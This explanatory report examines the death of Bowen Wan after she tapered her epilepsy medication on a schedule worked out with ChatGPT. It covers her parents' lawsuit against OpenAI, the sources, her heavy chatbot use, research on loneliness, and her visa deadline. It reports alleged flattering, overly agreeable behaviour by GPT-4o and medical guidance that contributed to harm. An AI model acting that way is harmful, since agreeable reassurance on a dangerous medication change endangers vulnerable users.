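# The job loss, visa pressure and heavy ChatGPT use that preceded Bowen Wan's death

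## Bowen Wan, the lawsuit and the sources

Bowen Wan was a software engineer from China who lived in Seattle and had severe epilepsy. She died there in February 2026, aged 31, days after coming off lamotrigine, the drug that had reduced her seizures. She had worked out a schedule for lowering the dose with ChatGPT. Her parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, on October 27, 2026. The same day, The New York Times published a long investigation by Teddy Rosenbluth. The newspaper had obtained the complete record of Wan's exchanges with ChatGPT.

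Together, the lawsuit and the investigation describe a woman under several pressures. Illness had isolated her from most people, and she spent hours a day with the chatbot. Amazon had laid her off, and her right to stay in the United States depended on finding another job. She also feared that her medicine was impairing her speech when she had to interview for jobs.

### Her life and illness

Wan was her parents' only child. She moved to the United States from a small village in China, according to Rosenbluth's article, which The Straits Times in Singapore also ran as *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Colliander (2026) writes in *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, a Swedish report on the case, that doctors diagnosed her epilepsy when she was 14. By 2019 she was a software engineer at Amazon, according to Cara (2026) in *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to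 Get Off Her Seizure Meds*; her field was machine learning.

One drug controlled her epilepsy for more than ten years, then stopped working. Her doctors tried others, many with serious side effects, but the seizures returned, on some days more than once. The doctors began to consider brain surgery. They also agreed that she could no longer do her job, and in 2021 she went on medical leave. These details come from Cara and from the Russian translation of the Times investigation, ИноСМИ's *Девушка доверилась советам ChatGPT о приеме лекарств. Это стоило ей жизни* (2026).

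While on leave, she rarely went out except to buy groceries. A seizure in public was humiliating and could be dangerous, and she dreaded having one in front of a stranger who did not know about her condition. She felt at ease discussing her illness only with her parents, who spoke to her by phone from China. They did not mind when she went quiet for a while to find a word. In early 2023 she opened a ChatGPT account.

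Lamotrigine eventually gave her lasting relief. Her doctors gradually raised the dose over the year or so before November 2025, and her seizures fell to several a month, according to a Chinese summary of the Times article, 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026). Lamotrigine was the drug she later gave up, and brief news reports make it easy to confuse with the one that had failed her. Her parents' lawyers say she took lamotrigine "for years", according to KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026), while the Chinese summary calls it a new drug. Both could be right if she started on a low dose well before it began to help.

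### Terms

Epilepsy is a brain disorder in which bursts of abnormal electrical activity cause repeated seizures, not all of which involve convulsions. In early February 2026, Bowen Wan was arguing with her father, Qun Wan, by phone when she stopped speaking. He thought she was having a seizure, called to her, and waited at least two minutes, longer than her earlier seizures had lasted.

Lamotrigine is an antiseizure drug that makes seizures less likely only while the patient keeps taking it. Wan took 400 milligrams a day. The US Food and Drug Administration warns on the drug's 2025 label that stopping abruptly may bring on more seizures, as EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes. The label calls for tapering the drug over at least two weeks, with the dose falling by about half each week. Wan's taper took about 25 days, longer than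 that minimum, but the label's guidance is for patients who, with their doctors, already have a reason to stop. Nicholas Poolos, her epilepsy specialist at UW Medicine in Seattle, told the Times that he would not have considered taking her off the drug, given her history.

SUDEP stands for sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Medical examiners use the term when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly and they can find no other cause, such as drowning, injury or poisoning. The death may follow a seizure, but the diagnosis does not require evidence of one.

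Wan mainly used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that generated text for ChatGPT. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after deciding that it had made the model too agreeable and flattering. The company removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

### The lawsuit

Bowen Wan's parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI, three related companies and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Their complaint contains eight claims, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death. Its central allegation is that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The parents want compensatory and punitive damages, and a court order requiring changes to ChatGPT's safeguards on medical advice.

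The Schenk Law Firm and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent them. The Law Center brings cases for families who blame social media and AI companies for harm to their children. The Schenk firm has posted the complaint on its website, and the Law Center has posted a press release. The suit joins a group of California cases against OpenAI that a single San Francisco judge handles together. The group dates from February 2026, and the caption on the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists suits first brought in Los Angeles and San Francisco.

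### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By 2019 | Wan works for Amazon as a software engineer | Cara |
| 2021 | She goes on medical leave | ИноСМИ |
| 2022 | She petitions for a green card, US permanent residence, through her employment | Cara |
| Early 2023 | She opens a ChatGPT account; the stored messages begin in February | Cara, 凤凰网 |
| May 2025 | She asks ChatGPT how a newly prescribed antidepressant might affect her thinking and her work | ИноСМИ |
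| November 2025 | On her 31st birthday she learns that Amazon is laying her off | 凤凰网 |
| January 16, 2026 | The lamotrigine taper begins | EconoTimes |
| January 29 | She sees her primary-care doctor, does not disclose the taper and declines a blood test for the drug | EconoTimes, Cara |
| Early February | She has the seizure on the phone with her father | ИноСМИ |
| By February 10 | She has stopped lamotrigine completely | Cara |
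| February 11 | She sends her last message, about a pain in her head | Colliander |
| On or about February 12 | She dies | EconoTimes |
| February 13 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | EconoTimes |
| February 14 | A family friend finds her body in her apartment | Cara |
| October 27 | Her parents file suit | EconoTimes |

The date of death is an estimate because nobody was with her when she died, and more than two days passed between her last message and the discovery of her body.

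### How much weight each source bears

The best authority on the death is the medical examiner of King County, which includes Seattle. The examiner takes no side in the lawsuit and gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). The complaint also cites a blood test after death that showed 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's range of 3 to 14. This fits the record of the taper and makes it very unlikely that Wan only talked about cutting the drug and kept taking her full dose. Neither finding proves that the taper killed her. Examiners give SUDEP as the cause when they have ruled out others, and people with epilepsy also die this way while taking their medicine.

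The chat logs are the best source for what Wan and ChatGPT said to each other. They contain more than 270,000 messages from February 2023 to February 2026. Wan wrote hers as events unfolded, with no lawsuit in view, so hindsight cannot have affected them. But the public has seen only a very small share of the logs, in excerpts that reporters and lawyers chose. Much of the conversation was in Chinese, so many of the English quotations are translations. Even the full logs would show only what Wan typed about her doses and symptoms, which may differ from what she took or felt.

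Some of the Times's findings also depend on judgement. Its reporters counted at least 158 occasions on which Wan expressed worry about reducing the drug, but another reader of the same logs might judge what qualified as a worry differently and reach a somewhat different total. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) instead gives the figure as the number of times she asked ChatGPT about her concerns, which suggests 158 separate questions.

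The interviews cover details missing from the logs, such as how she sounded on the phone and what her doctor knew. Poolos, for instance, told the Times that he had been unaware of ChatGPT's part in a request she sent him in 2025 to change her antidepressant. But he and her father, Qun Wan, were both speaking after her death, and both have something at stake because her father is a plaintiff and Poolos was responsible for her treatment.

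In an interview, the father recalled his daughter telling him during the February call that she had begun splitting her pills to cut her usual dose by a quarter. According to the logs, the taper had by then been under way for more than two weeks and had about a week left, so she was probably taking much less than that. She may have played down the reduction to calm him, or he may misremember the amount. His account is therefore poor evidence of how much she was taking, though it is good evidence that he knew about a reduction and begged her to listen to her doctors.

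The complaint is detailed, but it is the weakest evidence of the four sources because the parents' lawyers wrote it to win a case and no court has tested it. Anyone with access to the logs can check the passages the lawyers quote from them. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI put user growth ahead of safety, a claim about the company's motives that cannot be settled from the logs. The coverage gives OpenAI's side mostly through a short statement by a spokesman, Drew Pusateri, who called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

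Nearly all the other reporting is based on the complaint, the Times article or both. WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station, summarises the Times and KIRO 7, a Seattle station that worked from the lawsuit. Cara combines the complaint with the Times article, as does *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Agreement between these outlets adds little evidence for a detail, because they often took it from the same source.

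### Details that reports blur

Wan had been on medical leave from Amazon since 2021 and was still on leave when she was laid off in late 2025. Several accounts call her an Amazon engineer who lost her job, which gives the impression that she had been working until then. She had already been isolated for four years when the layoff took away an employer she hoped to return to and, with it, the basis of her stay in the country.

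Harrison Dupré writes that Wan died of a seizure. That may well be true, but the examiner went only as far as a finding of SUDEP. No one witnessed her death, so a final seizure is an inference from her history and the symptoms she had been describing to ChatGPT.

Reports also disagree about when she sent her last message on February 11. 凤凰网 says it was after 11 p.m., while other coverage gives 8 p.m. Pacific time. The three-hour gap matches the time difference between New York and Seattle, so the later figure is probably in Eastern time, and Wan most likely sent her last message some time after 8 p.m. Pacific.

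## How much she used ChatGPT and for what

### From practical questions to a friend

Bowen Wan's illness had already isolated her when she opened her ChatGPT account in early 2023. She was too afraid of having a seizure among strangers to make new friends, and her parents' frequent calls were her main contact with other people.

Her first questions to ChatGPT covered relationships, health insurance and disability benefits, according to ИноСМИ's translation of the New York Times investigation. The questions about insurance and benefits were ordinary ones for someone on long medical leave. Over time she also brought it small private matters, worries, plans and ideas about her future, according to *31岁华人女工程师之死，和ChatGPT的“致命”建议* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet APPSO.

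By 2025, some of her sessions ran for hours, late into the night. Midnight in Seattle is afternoon in China, so her parents would normally have been awake, though perhaps at work. Typing to a chatbot may have been easier for her than a call because she could take her time finding words and nobody would see a seizure interrupt the conversation, but this is a guess based on her circumstances.

In March 2025, after two years of using ChatGPT, she told it that she was starting to think of it as a friend and didn't know why. This was eight months before she learned of the layoff and about a month before OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update that it judged too flattering. Neither event can have started the attachment, although both may have affected what followed.

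She also began to phone her parents less and to take more of her personal questions to the chatbot. The evidence for the drop in calls is weaker than the evidence for the friendship message. Chat logs do not record phone calls, and nobody has published a count, so this detail probably rests on what her parents remember. She and her father were still speaking by phone in February 2026.

### Counting the messages

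News reports most often repeat that Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, or over 210 a day. If writing each message and reading the reply took her a minute, she would have spent about three and a half hours a day on them.

Reports disagree about whether Wan sent about 1,500 messages a week herself or whether that figure includes ChatGPT's replies. ИноСМИ, 凤凰网 and APPSO all write that she sent them. Bored Panda's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* says she exchanged that many with ChatGPT, which would include the replies and halve the number she sent. Cara gives the weekly average right after the total for both sides, without saying whose messages the average counts. A photo caption in The Straits Times says Wan averaged that many messages, which supports the first reading but does not settle the question. The number of outlets supporting each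 reading does not settle it either, because they all took the figure from the Times.

The total is a better test of each reading. The 270,000 messages in the chat logs cover about 156 weeks, an average of roughly 1,730 a week for Wan and ChatGPT together. The table splits the total between 2025 and the other 104 weeks under each reading, assuming ChatGPT sent one reply to every message from Wan.

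| | If 1,500 a week covers both sides | If 1,500 a week covers only Wan |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in 2025, both sides | 78,000 | 156,000 |
| Messages in the other 104 weeks, both sides | 192,000 | 114,000 |
| Weekly average in 2025, both sides | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Weekly average in the other weeks, both sides | about 1,850 | about 1,100 |

If the 1,500 messages included ChatGPT's replies, she would have used ChatGPT at a lower rate in 2025 than in the rest of the period. That fits poorly with the Times's other findings about 2025: sessions lasting hours, the friendship message and fewer calls home. If all 1,500 were hers, she used ChatGPT in 2025 at nearly three times her average rate in the rest of the period.

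The lower reading could still be right if she wrote an enormous number of messages in her last weeks. APPSO reports that she turned to ChatGPT more and more as her job, health and immigration status became uncertain, but gives no figures for the increase. If she and ChatGPT exchanged a steady 1,500 messages a week from the start until the end of 2025, about 45,000 would be left for the roughly six weeks she lived in 2026, or more than 1,000 a day. Any growth between 2023 and 2025 would raise that number. She was writing a great deal while she reduced her lamotrigine, so a burst is possible, but one of that size is unlikely.

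The record may also hold more than one reply to each message. When a user asks ChatGPT to try an answer again, for instance, the stored conversation can keep both versions. Under the higher reading, extra replies would raise the share of the 270,000 that belongs to 2025 and make the growth in her use steeper. Wan herself therefore most likely wrote more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025.

### How far she was from an ordinary user

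The best comparison for that year is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. According to a passage quoted in National Review, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. Wan was writing nearly 60 times as many, or almost 30 times as many if half of the 1,500 were ChatGPT's replies.

The average includes many people who open ChatGPT once or twice a week, as well as some programmers and writers who work with it all day. Some heavy users were therefore closer to Wan's level of use than the 60-fold difference suggests, but the averages don't show how many people wrote as much as she did.

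OpenAI reported that people send ChatGPT about 50% more messages a day six months after they sign up, and that the range of work they do with it nearly doubles, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). Wan's use also broadened, from a few practical subjects to most parts of her life. But a 50% increase would bring the average user in July 2025 to only about 39 messages a week.

Message counts in other lawsuits against OpenAI are closer to hers. In the amended complaint in Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), lawyers for a 30-year-old cybersecurity professional allege that he sent more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours in May 2025. He came to believe, while talking to ChatGPT, that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in April 2025, allege in Tech Justice Law Project's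 *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* that ChatGPT contributed to his death. The Guardian reported from the court filing that he exchanged up to 650 messages a day with it.

Both of those daily rates are well above Wan's average of 210, but they are peaks, while hers is averaged over a year. Lawyers also choose which numbers go into a complaint, and a plaintiff who used ChatGPT lightly would have little reason to give a count. These cases show that other users have reached very high rates, but not how often heavy use ends in harm.

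### How common her questions were

The amount Wan used ChatGPT was much more unusual than what she used it for. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the company's summary of the working paper, describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations. About 70% of use was unrelated to work. The researchers classed 49% of messages as asking (seeking information or advice) and 40% as doing (having ChatGPT produce something, such as a draft or code). The other 11% were expressing, in which the user wanted neither an answer nor a product. The conversations of Wan's that reporters have described are mostly asking, with some doing, such as when she had ChatGPT help word a request to her doctor. The remark about friendship counts as expressing.

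Estimates of how often people ask ChatGPT for personal advice depend heavily on the definition. In the working paper, relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages, and health, fitness, beauty and self-care together made up 5.7%. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a much higher share, citing a New York Times report of November 29, 2026. In the document, which an OpenAI employee shared with the newspaper, life advice accounted for about 15% of conversations, nearly half of them about relationships and other problems between people.

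The earlier study counted messages under narrow headings and the internal document counted conversations under a broad one, so the gap does not prove that such use has grown eightfold. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, counted people instead and found that about 6% of users had sought personal guidance in the 1.5 million interactions it reviewed from December 2025. Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a great many people, since it had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with the company's Adam Fry.

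*AI as a Healthcare Ally*, a report OpenAI published in January 2026, said that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health care and that the subject accounted for over 5% of all messages. About seven in ten of these conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. Users sent well over a million messages a week about health insurance alone, for example to compare plans or dispute bills. OpenAI has a commercial interest in presenting ChatGPT as useful to patients, but only the company can count the messages.

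Those figures suggest why people ask a chatbot. It answers at night, costs little or nothing, and will go through an insurance letter line by line. Some people in the Times report had other reasons. A couple in their forties used ChatGPT as a mediator because it slowed their arguments, and a hedge-fund worker in his twenties used chatbots to interpret messages from women he was dating. Wan had most of these reasons at once. She had a complicated illness, insurance and benefits to manage, questions about relationships, and few people to ask.

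Faisal reports that the OpenAI team responsible for the model's behaviour reviewed what ChatGPT told people about their relationships. The team warned that ChatGPT could heighten a user's emotions, start analysing before gathering enough background, and give firm answers to questions that nobody could answer reliably. OpenAI told the Times that mental-health experts were helping it develop a test of how new versions handle such questions.

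### Loneliness and reliance

Researchers have studied whether heavy chatbot use is associated with loneliness and whether one causes the other. The most relevant experiment is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They had 981 people use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, the model Wan mainly used, daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use the person could not easily control.

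The random assignments made only modest differences. People who spoke to ChatGPT at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but the advantage shrank among heavier users. Those assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent. The clearer pattern was that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less.

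That last result does not establish cause, because Fang and colleagues randomised the format and the topic but let participants decide how long to spend beyond the few minutes a day that the study asked for. People who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have chosen to talk to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Its participants used ChatGPT far less than Wan did. The whole group produced a little over 300,000 messages in four weeks, or about 11 per person per day. Wan and ChatGPT alone produced nearly as many over three years.

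Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT studied ordinary users in a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find signs of emotional engagement, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Most conversations contained few such signs. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them, and people in this group were more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend. Wan's message of March 2025 fits that description closely. But the survey measured feelings at only one time, so it cannot show whether the attachment or the heavy use came first.

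In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With the 800 million weekly users it had then, that comes to about 1.2 million people.

Experiments that do test cause have produced mixed results. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot. It helped about as much as talking to another person and more than watching videos, and the relief recurred over a week of daily sessions. The effect seemed to depend largely on whether people felt heard. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia ran a longer trial with almost 300 first-year students. Every day for two weeks, each student exchanged messages with a supportive chatbot or a student they did not know,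 or wrote a short journal entry. The students who wrote to another person became less lonely, but those who wrote to the chatbot did no better than those who kept a journal.

The two findings are compatible. A conversation can ease loneliness for an evening without giving a person any more friends a fortnight later. The relief would still be a good reason to come back the next night. If those evenings replaced conversations with other people, the person could end up lonelier even though each session had helped. Neither experiment lasted long enough to test that. The students in Vancouver had also just arrived at a university full of possible friends, so they are a poor match for someone who seldom left her flat.

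*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), by Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford, covered people whose situation was closer to Wan's. It surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and analysed more than 4,000 chat sessions donated by 244 of them. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship. Those who did reported lower well-being, especially if they used the chatbots intensively, disclosed a lot about themselves and had little support from other people. By 2025 all three conditions applied to Wan, except that she had her parents' support. This study is also a snapshot, and people who already felt worse may have turned to chatbots for company.

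Wan's illness cut her off from other people from 2021, at least a year before she had a ChatGPT account, so the chatbot did not cause her original isolation. The surveys also best support the view that loneliness leads people to use chatbots. It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT then deepened her isolation. She phoned home less as she wrote to it more, and she had so few other contacts that each call she skipped was a large part of her social life. But her health, her mood and the antidepressant prescribed in 2025 could also have made her less inclined to call. None of these studies followed people who wrote close to 1,500 messages a week for a year, so their averages are a weak guide to how much such use could change someone.

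## The layoff and the immigration deadline

### The notice

Bowen Wan learned on her 31st birthday, in November 2025, that Amazon was cutting her job. 凤凰网 reported that she was still on medical leave and was waiting for the company's lawyers to supply documents for her permanent residence application. According to the same article, she had to find work by mid-February 2026 to stay in the United States.

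That left her about three months. She had not worked since 2021, she worried about how she would come across in interviews, and she needed an employer willing to sponsor a foreign worker.

Amazon announced its big round of layoffs on October 28, 2025, though Cara writes that it did so in November. Beth Galetti, who runs human resources at Amazon, told staff that the company would eliminate about 14,000 corporate jobs, roughly 4% of its office workforce. She said the company wanted fewer layers of management and less bureaucracy. Amazon's notice to Washington State covered 2,303 jobs there, and software engineers were the largest group.

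Wan therefore heard about her layoff at least four days after the announcement, and perhaps several weeks after. Amazon may have told some people in the October round later than others, or she may have lost her job in a smaller, unannounced cut. The state's public listing gives job counts but no names, so it doesn't show which happened.

Amazon announced another 16,000 corporate job cuts on January 28, 2026. By then Wan had been reducing her lamotrigine for twelve days, and mid-February was less than three weeks away. Many of the affected workers were also based around Seattle, so she faced more competition for the same kind of job.

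### The notice period

US employers can usually dismiss people without notice, but the federal WARN Act of 1988 generally requires companies with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff. Washington state's version, which took effect in July 2025, also requires 60 days' notice and applies to employers with 50 or more workers in the state.

Amazon gave most people in the October round of layoffs 90 days to look for another job inside the company. Someone in that position often stops work at once but remains an employee until the period ends. This matters for foreign workers because immigration rules depend on when employment ends, not on when the person is notified or stops working.

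A 90-day period would fit the dates in Wan's case. If Amazon told her on November 17, for example, the period would have ended on February 15. The coverage does not give her exact birthday, but any date near the middle of November puts her last day near the middle of February.

During the 90 days, she also had one option that did not require a new sponsor, which was to find another role at Amazon. The company could then have kept her on its own visa petition or filed an amended one. But she would have had to persuade a hiring manager to take someone who had been on leave for four years, while the company was laying off thousands of engineers.

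### Why medical leave did not protect her job

The federal Family and Medical Leave Act entitles eligible employees to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for a serious illness, after which they can return to the same job or an equivalent one. An employer can still eliminate the job during the leave, but it must be able to show that it would have done so even if the employee had been at work.

Wan had been away for four years, far longer than the federal leave entitlement, so her leave must have had another basis, such as Amazon's own policy or an accommodation for her disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act would have prohibited Amazon from laying her off because of her epilepsy, but not from including her in a cut it was making for other reasons.

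Washington's 2025 law goes further than the federal one by generally barring employers from including anyone on the state's paid family and medical leave in a mass layoff. This probably did not help Wan, because the state programme usually pays for up to 12 weeks of leave a year for a worker's own illness, and she would have needed 820 hours of recent work to qualify again.

Her parents have not sued Amazon, and none of the coverage suggests that the company selected her because she was ill.

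### Which visa she held

Reports on the case do not name Wan's visa. The most likely one is the H-1B, the main US visa for jobs that normally require a degree in a specialised field. Technology companies use it heavily to hire software engineers.

Her history supports that guess. She had a computing degree from Arizona State University, according to *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死*, from the Chinese news site 中国侨网 (2026). Foreign graduates in technical subjects can work for up to three years on their student status. Wan was at Amazon by 2019, so that period would have run out well before 2025. The L-1, a visa for staff a company transfers from abroad, requires at least a year's work for the company outside the United States and lasts at most seven years. H-1B status normally lasts six years, but the government can extend it for someone whose green card case has reached a certain stage.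 Wan's green card case had begun by 2022.

She could also have held an O-1, a visa for people with extraordinary ability in their field. Which visa she had makes little difference to the deadline, because the same grace period applies to the H-1B, L-1 and O-1.

### How the visa depended on Amazon

A company that wants to employ someone on an H-1B visa files a petition with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) for a particular worker to do a particular job. If USCIS approves the petition, the approval allows the worker to do only that job for that employer, so an H-1B engineer cannot make up for a lost salary by freelancing or working in a shop.

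Long sick leave does not necessarily end this permission. H-1B workers who are too ill to work can keep the status as long as they remain employed, and the employer does not have to pay wages during medical leave. If Wan had an H-1B, she could have spent four years on leave without losing her right to live in Seattle. She would have lost the basis for that right once Amazon ended her employment, even though her health had improved.

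Permission to work for the old employer ends on the last day of employment. The employer must notify USCIS, and if it dismissed an H-1B worker early, it must offer to pay the reasonable cost of the journey home. Another company can hire the worker by filing its own petition. If the worker is still in lawful status when USCIS receives the petition, they can start the new job then, without waiting for a decision.

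Before filing a petition, the new employer must get the Labor Department to certify a statement about the job's pay and conditions, which normally takes seven working days. Its lawyers also need time to prepare the rest of the petition. For a petition to reach USCIS by mid-February, Wan would have needed a job offer by about the end of January. Technology companies often take several weeks to interview an engineer, so she would have had to start interviewing around the new year. She first asked ChatGPT about lowering her lamotrigine for interviews in January.

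### The 60-day grace period

A federal regulation in force since January 2017 lets people in several work visa categories stay in the United States for up to 60 consecutive days after their employment ends. They may not work during that time unless they have separate permission.

The grace period lasts at most 60 days. It ends sooner if the worker's authorised stay expires, and the government can shorten it. A worker can use it once in each approved period of stay. USCIS starts the count on the day after employment ends, and usually treats the last day for which the employer paid a salary as the end of employment. This test fits poorly if Wan was on unpaid leave, as she may have been, because her last paid day could have been long before Amazon formally ended her employment. In that case, the formal end date is the sensible one to use.

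If that date was February 15, 2026, the first day of the grace period would have been February 16, and a full 60 days would have run to April 16. She could have been allowed to stay for two months after her permission to work for Amazon ended in mid-February.

This does not match the reports that she had to find work by mid-February to stay in the country. The date can be read in two ways. The table uses February 15 for mid-February and November 17 as an example of when she heard.

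| | Mid-February was the end of her employment | Mid-February was the end of her grace period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon tells her | November 17, 2025 | November 17, 2025 |
| Employment ends | February 15, 2026 | December 17, 2025 |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 30 days |
| Full grace period ends | April 16, 2026 | February 15, 2026 |

The first reading is much more likely. Under the second, Amazon would have given her only 30 days. Even if her birthday was November 1, she would have had 46 days, still short of the 60 required in a mass layoff and about half of what Amazon offered most people that autumn. Either the coverage or Wan herself probably described the end of her employment as the end of her right to stay.

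The second reading is still possible. She may have lost her job in a cut too small for the notice laws to apply, or Amazon may have ended her employment early and paid her for the remaining time. Her authorised stay may also have been due to expire in February for reasons unrelated to the layoff, leaving little or no grace period. Amazon's termination letter and her immigration papers would show what happened.

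When the lamotrigine taper began on January 16, she had 30 days left if the deadline was February 15, or 90 if it was April 16. On the first reading, which gives the April deadline, she was still an Amazon employee when she died on or about February 12, with up to nine weeks left for another company to sponsor her.

It is unclear whether she knew this. If she believed she had to leave in mid-February, she would have felt the same pressure even if she was wrong. The extra two months would have helped, but she would have had no salary, and to get an offer in April she would still have needed to interview in February and March.

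### Other ways to stay

The options USCIS lists for people who lose a sponsored job include applying for visitor or student status before the 60 days are up. Applicants can generally remain in the country while the agency considers the application. Neither status would have allowed Wan to take an ordinary engineering job, but she could have kept looking for one, and a new employer could then have applied to move her back to a work visa.

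A less familiar option, a one-year work permit, might have suited Wan better. It is available to people with an approved green card petition who are still waiting for a place and face "compelling circumstances", which USCIS says can include serious illness and disability. Wan had severe epilepsy and a petition from 2022, so she could have argued that she qualified. However, the permit is discretionary, and she may have reached the front of the queue too soon to be eligible. The published parts of the chat logs do not show whether she or ChatGPT considered it.

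Most people who run out of options return to their home countries. *Laid off on H-1B* (Maqsood, 2026) reports that an Indian software engineer on an H-1B visa had 60 days to sell his house and return to India after losing his job. In the headline, he credits the grace period with saving his life. *Meta layoff forces H-1B worker to leave US* (Mullick, 2026) describes a former Meta employee who was also leaving for India because the layoff had ended his permission to work.

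Going home to China would have reunited Wan with her parents, but it would have taken her away from the specialists who had finally found a drug that worked. She would also have had to abandon or restart a green card case that had been under way for at least three years. Reporters wrote that she was trying to stay, but did not explain how she weighed these considerations.

### The green card

A green card would have freed her from all of this, because permanent residence does not depend on keeping a particular job. Many people in technology have moved from a temporary work visa to permanent residence. *From H-1B to CEO* (Bishop, 2026) describes how Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, did so and then became a US citizen.

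For most sponsored workers, the employer first advertises the job and asks the Labor Department to certify that no qualified US worker is available for it. The employer then petitions USCIS, which checks that the worker is qualified and that the company can pay the salary. Some categories, such as the one for people with extraordinary ability, don't require the advertising. Cara writes that Wan petitioned for an employment-based green card in 2022, but the company usually files that petition on the worker's behalf.

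Applicants then join a queue for a green card. Congress allows about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for workers' spouses and children, and people born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of them. Applicants born in China and India face long waits because far more of them apply than the limit allows. The limit depends on country of birth, not nationality. Law360 describes Wan as a Chinese national, and she was also born in China.

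An applicant's place in the queue usually dates from the day the employer asked the Labor Department for certification. Each month the State Department publishes the dates it has reached. In autumn 2025, Chinese-born applicants in the two main employer-sponsored categories could file their final applications if their places dated from roughly 2021 or earlier. If Amazon began Wan's case in 2021 and filed the petition in 2022, she would have become able to file hers at about the time Cara says her application was ready for evaluation. This timeline is inferred from the published dates, and she may have been in another category.

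The last stage is the application for permanent residence. The applicant sends USCIS personal records, evidence that the job is still on offer, and the results of a medical examination, which have had to be included with the application since December 2024. Wan asked ChatGPT about this examination. The doctor checks for certain infectious diseases, missing vaccinations, drug addiction, and disorders associated with dangerous behaviour. Epilepsy is not in itself a reason for refusal.

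A layoff has different effects at different points in this process.

| Stage | Effect of losing the job | When another employer can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Labor Department certification | The case normally ends | It must start a new case |
| Petition filed but not approved | The case normally ends when the employer withdraws | It must start a new case |
| Petition approved, worker in the queue | The job offer is gone, but the worker usually keeps the place in the queue | It must obtain its own certification and petition |
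| Final application pending for less than 180 days | The application is at risk because it still depends on the original offer | Usually after 180 days, if the application is still pending |
| Final application pending for 180 days or more | The worker can usually continue | At once, if the new job is in the same or a similar occupation |
| Green card issued | None | No sponsor is needed |

Wan's situation seems to have fallen between the third and fourth rows. She had reached the front of the queue but was still waiting for papers from the company's lawyers, which suggests that she had not filed the final application.

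Wan lost her job at a bad time. Once USCIS has accepted a final application, the applicant can stay in the country while it is pending, even after a work visa ends, and can apply for a work permit that is not tied to one employer. But the application depends on the employer intending to give the worker the job when the green card arrives. After Amazon had decided to eliminate Wan's position, its lawyers could hardly provide evidence that the position was still open to her. The papers may have been late for ordinary reasons in October, but by the end of November there may have been no job for them to document.

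Filing a few weeks earlier would have helped, though perhaps not enough. If she had applied on October 1, 2025, the 180 days would have passed on March 30, 2026, about six weeks after her likely last day at Amazon. If she had applied on December 1, they would have passed on May 30. In either case she could have stayed in Seattle while the application was pending, but Amazon could have endangered the application by withdrawing its petition if USCIS had not yet approved the petition or had approved it only recently.

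She would have kept her place in the queue even if Amazon had withdrawn its petition, provided USCIS had approved it at least 180 days earlier, as seems likely for a petition filed in 2022. A new employer could have used that place after completing its own certification and petition, but in late 2025 the certification alone usually took more than a year. In the meantime, Amazon's approved petition would normally have let the new employer extend her H-1B, if that was her visa, beyond the usual six years.

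A new job by mid-February would therefore have preserved her right to stay and her place in the queue, but she could not have resumed the green card application where Amazon had left it. She would have depended on a sponsor for perhaps two more years, and her need to perform well at work would have continued long after the interviews.

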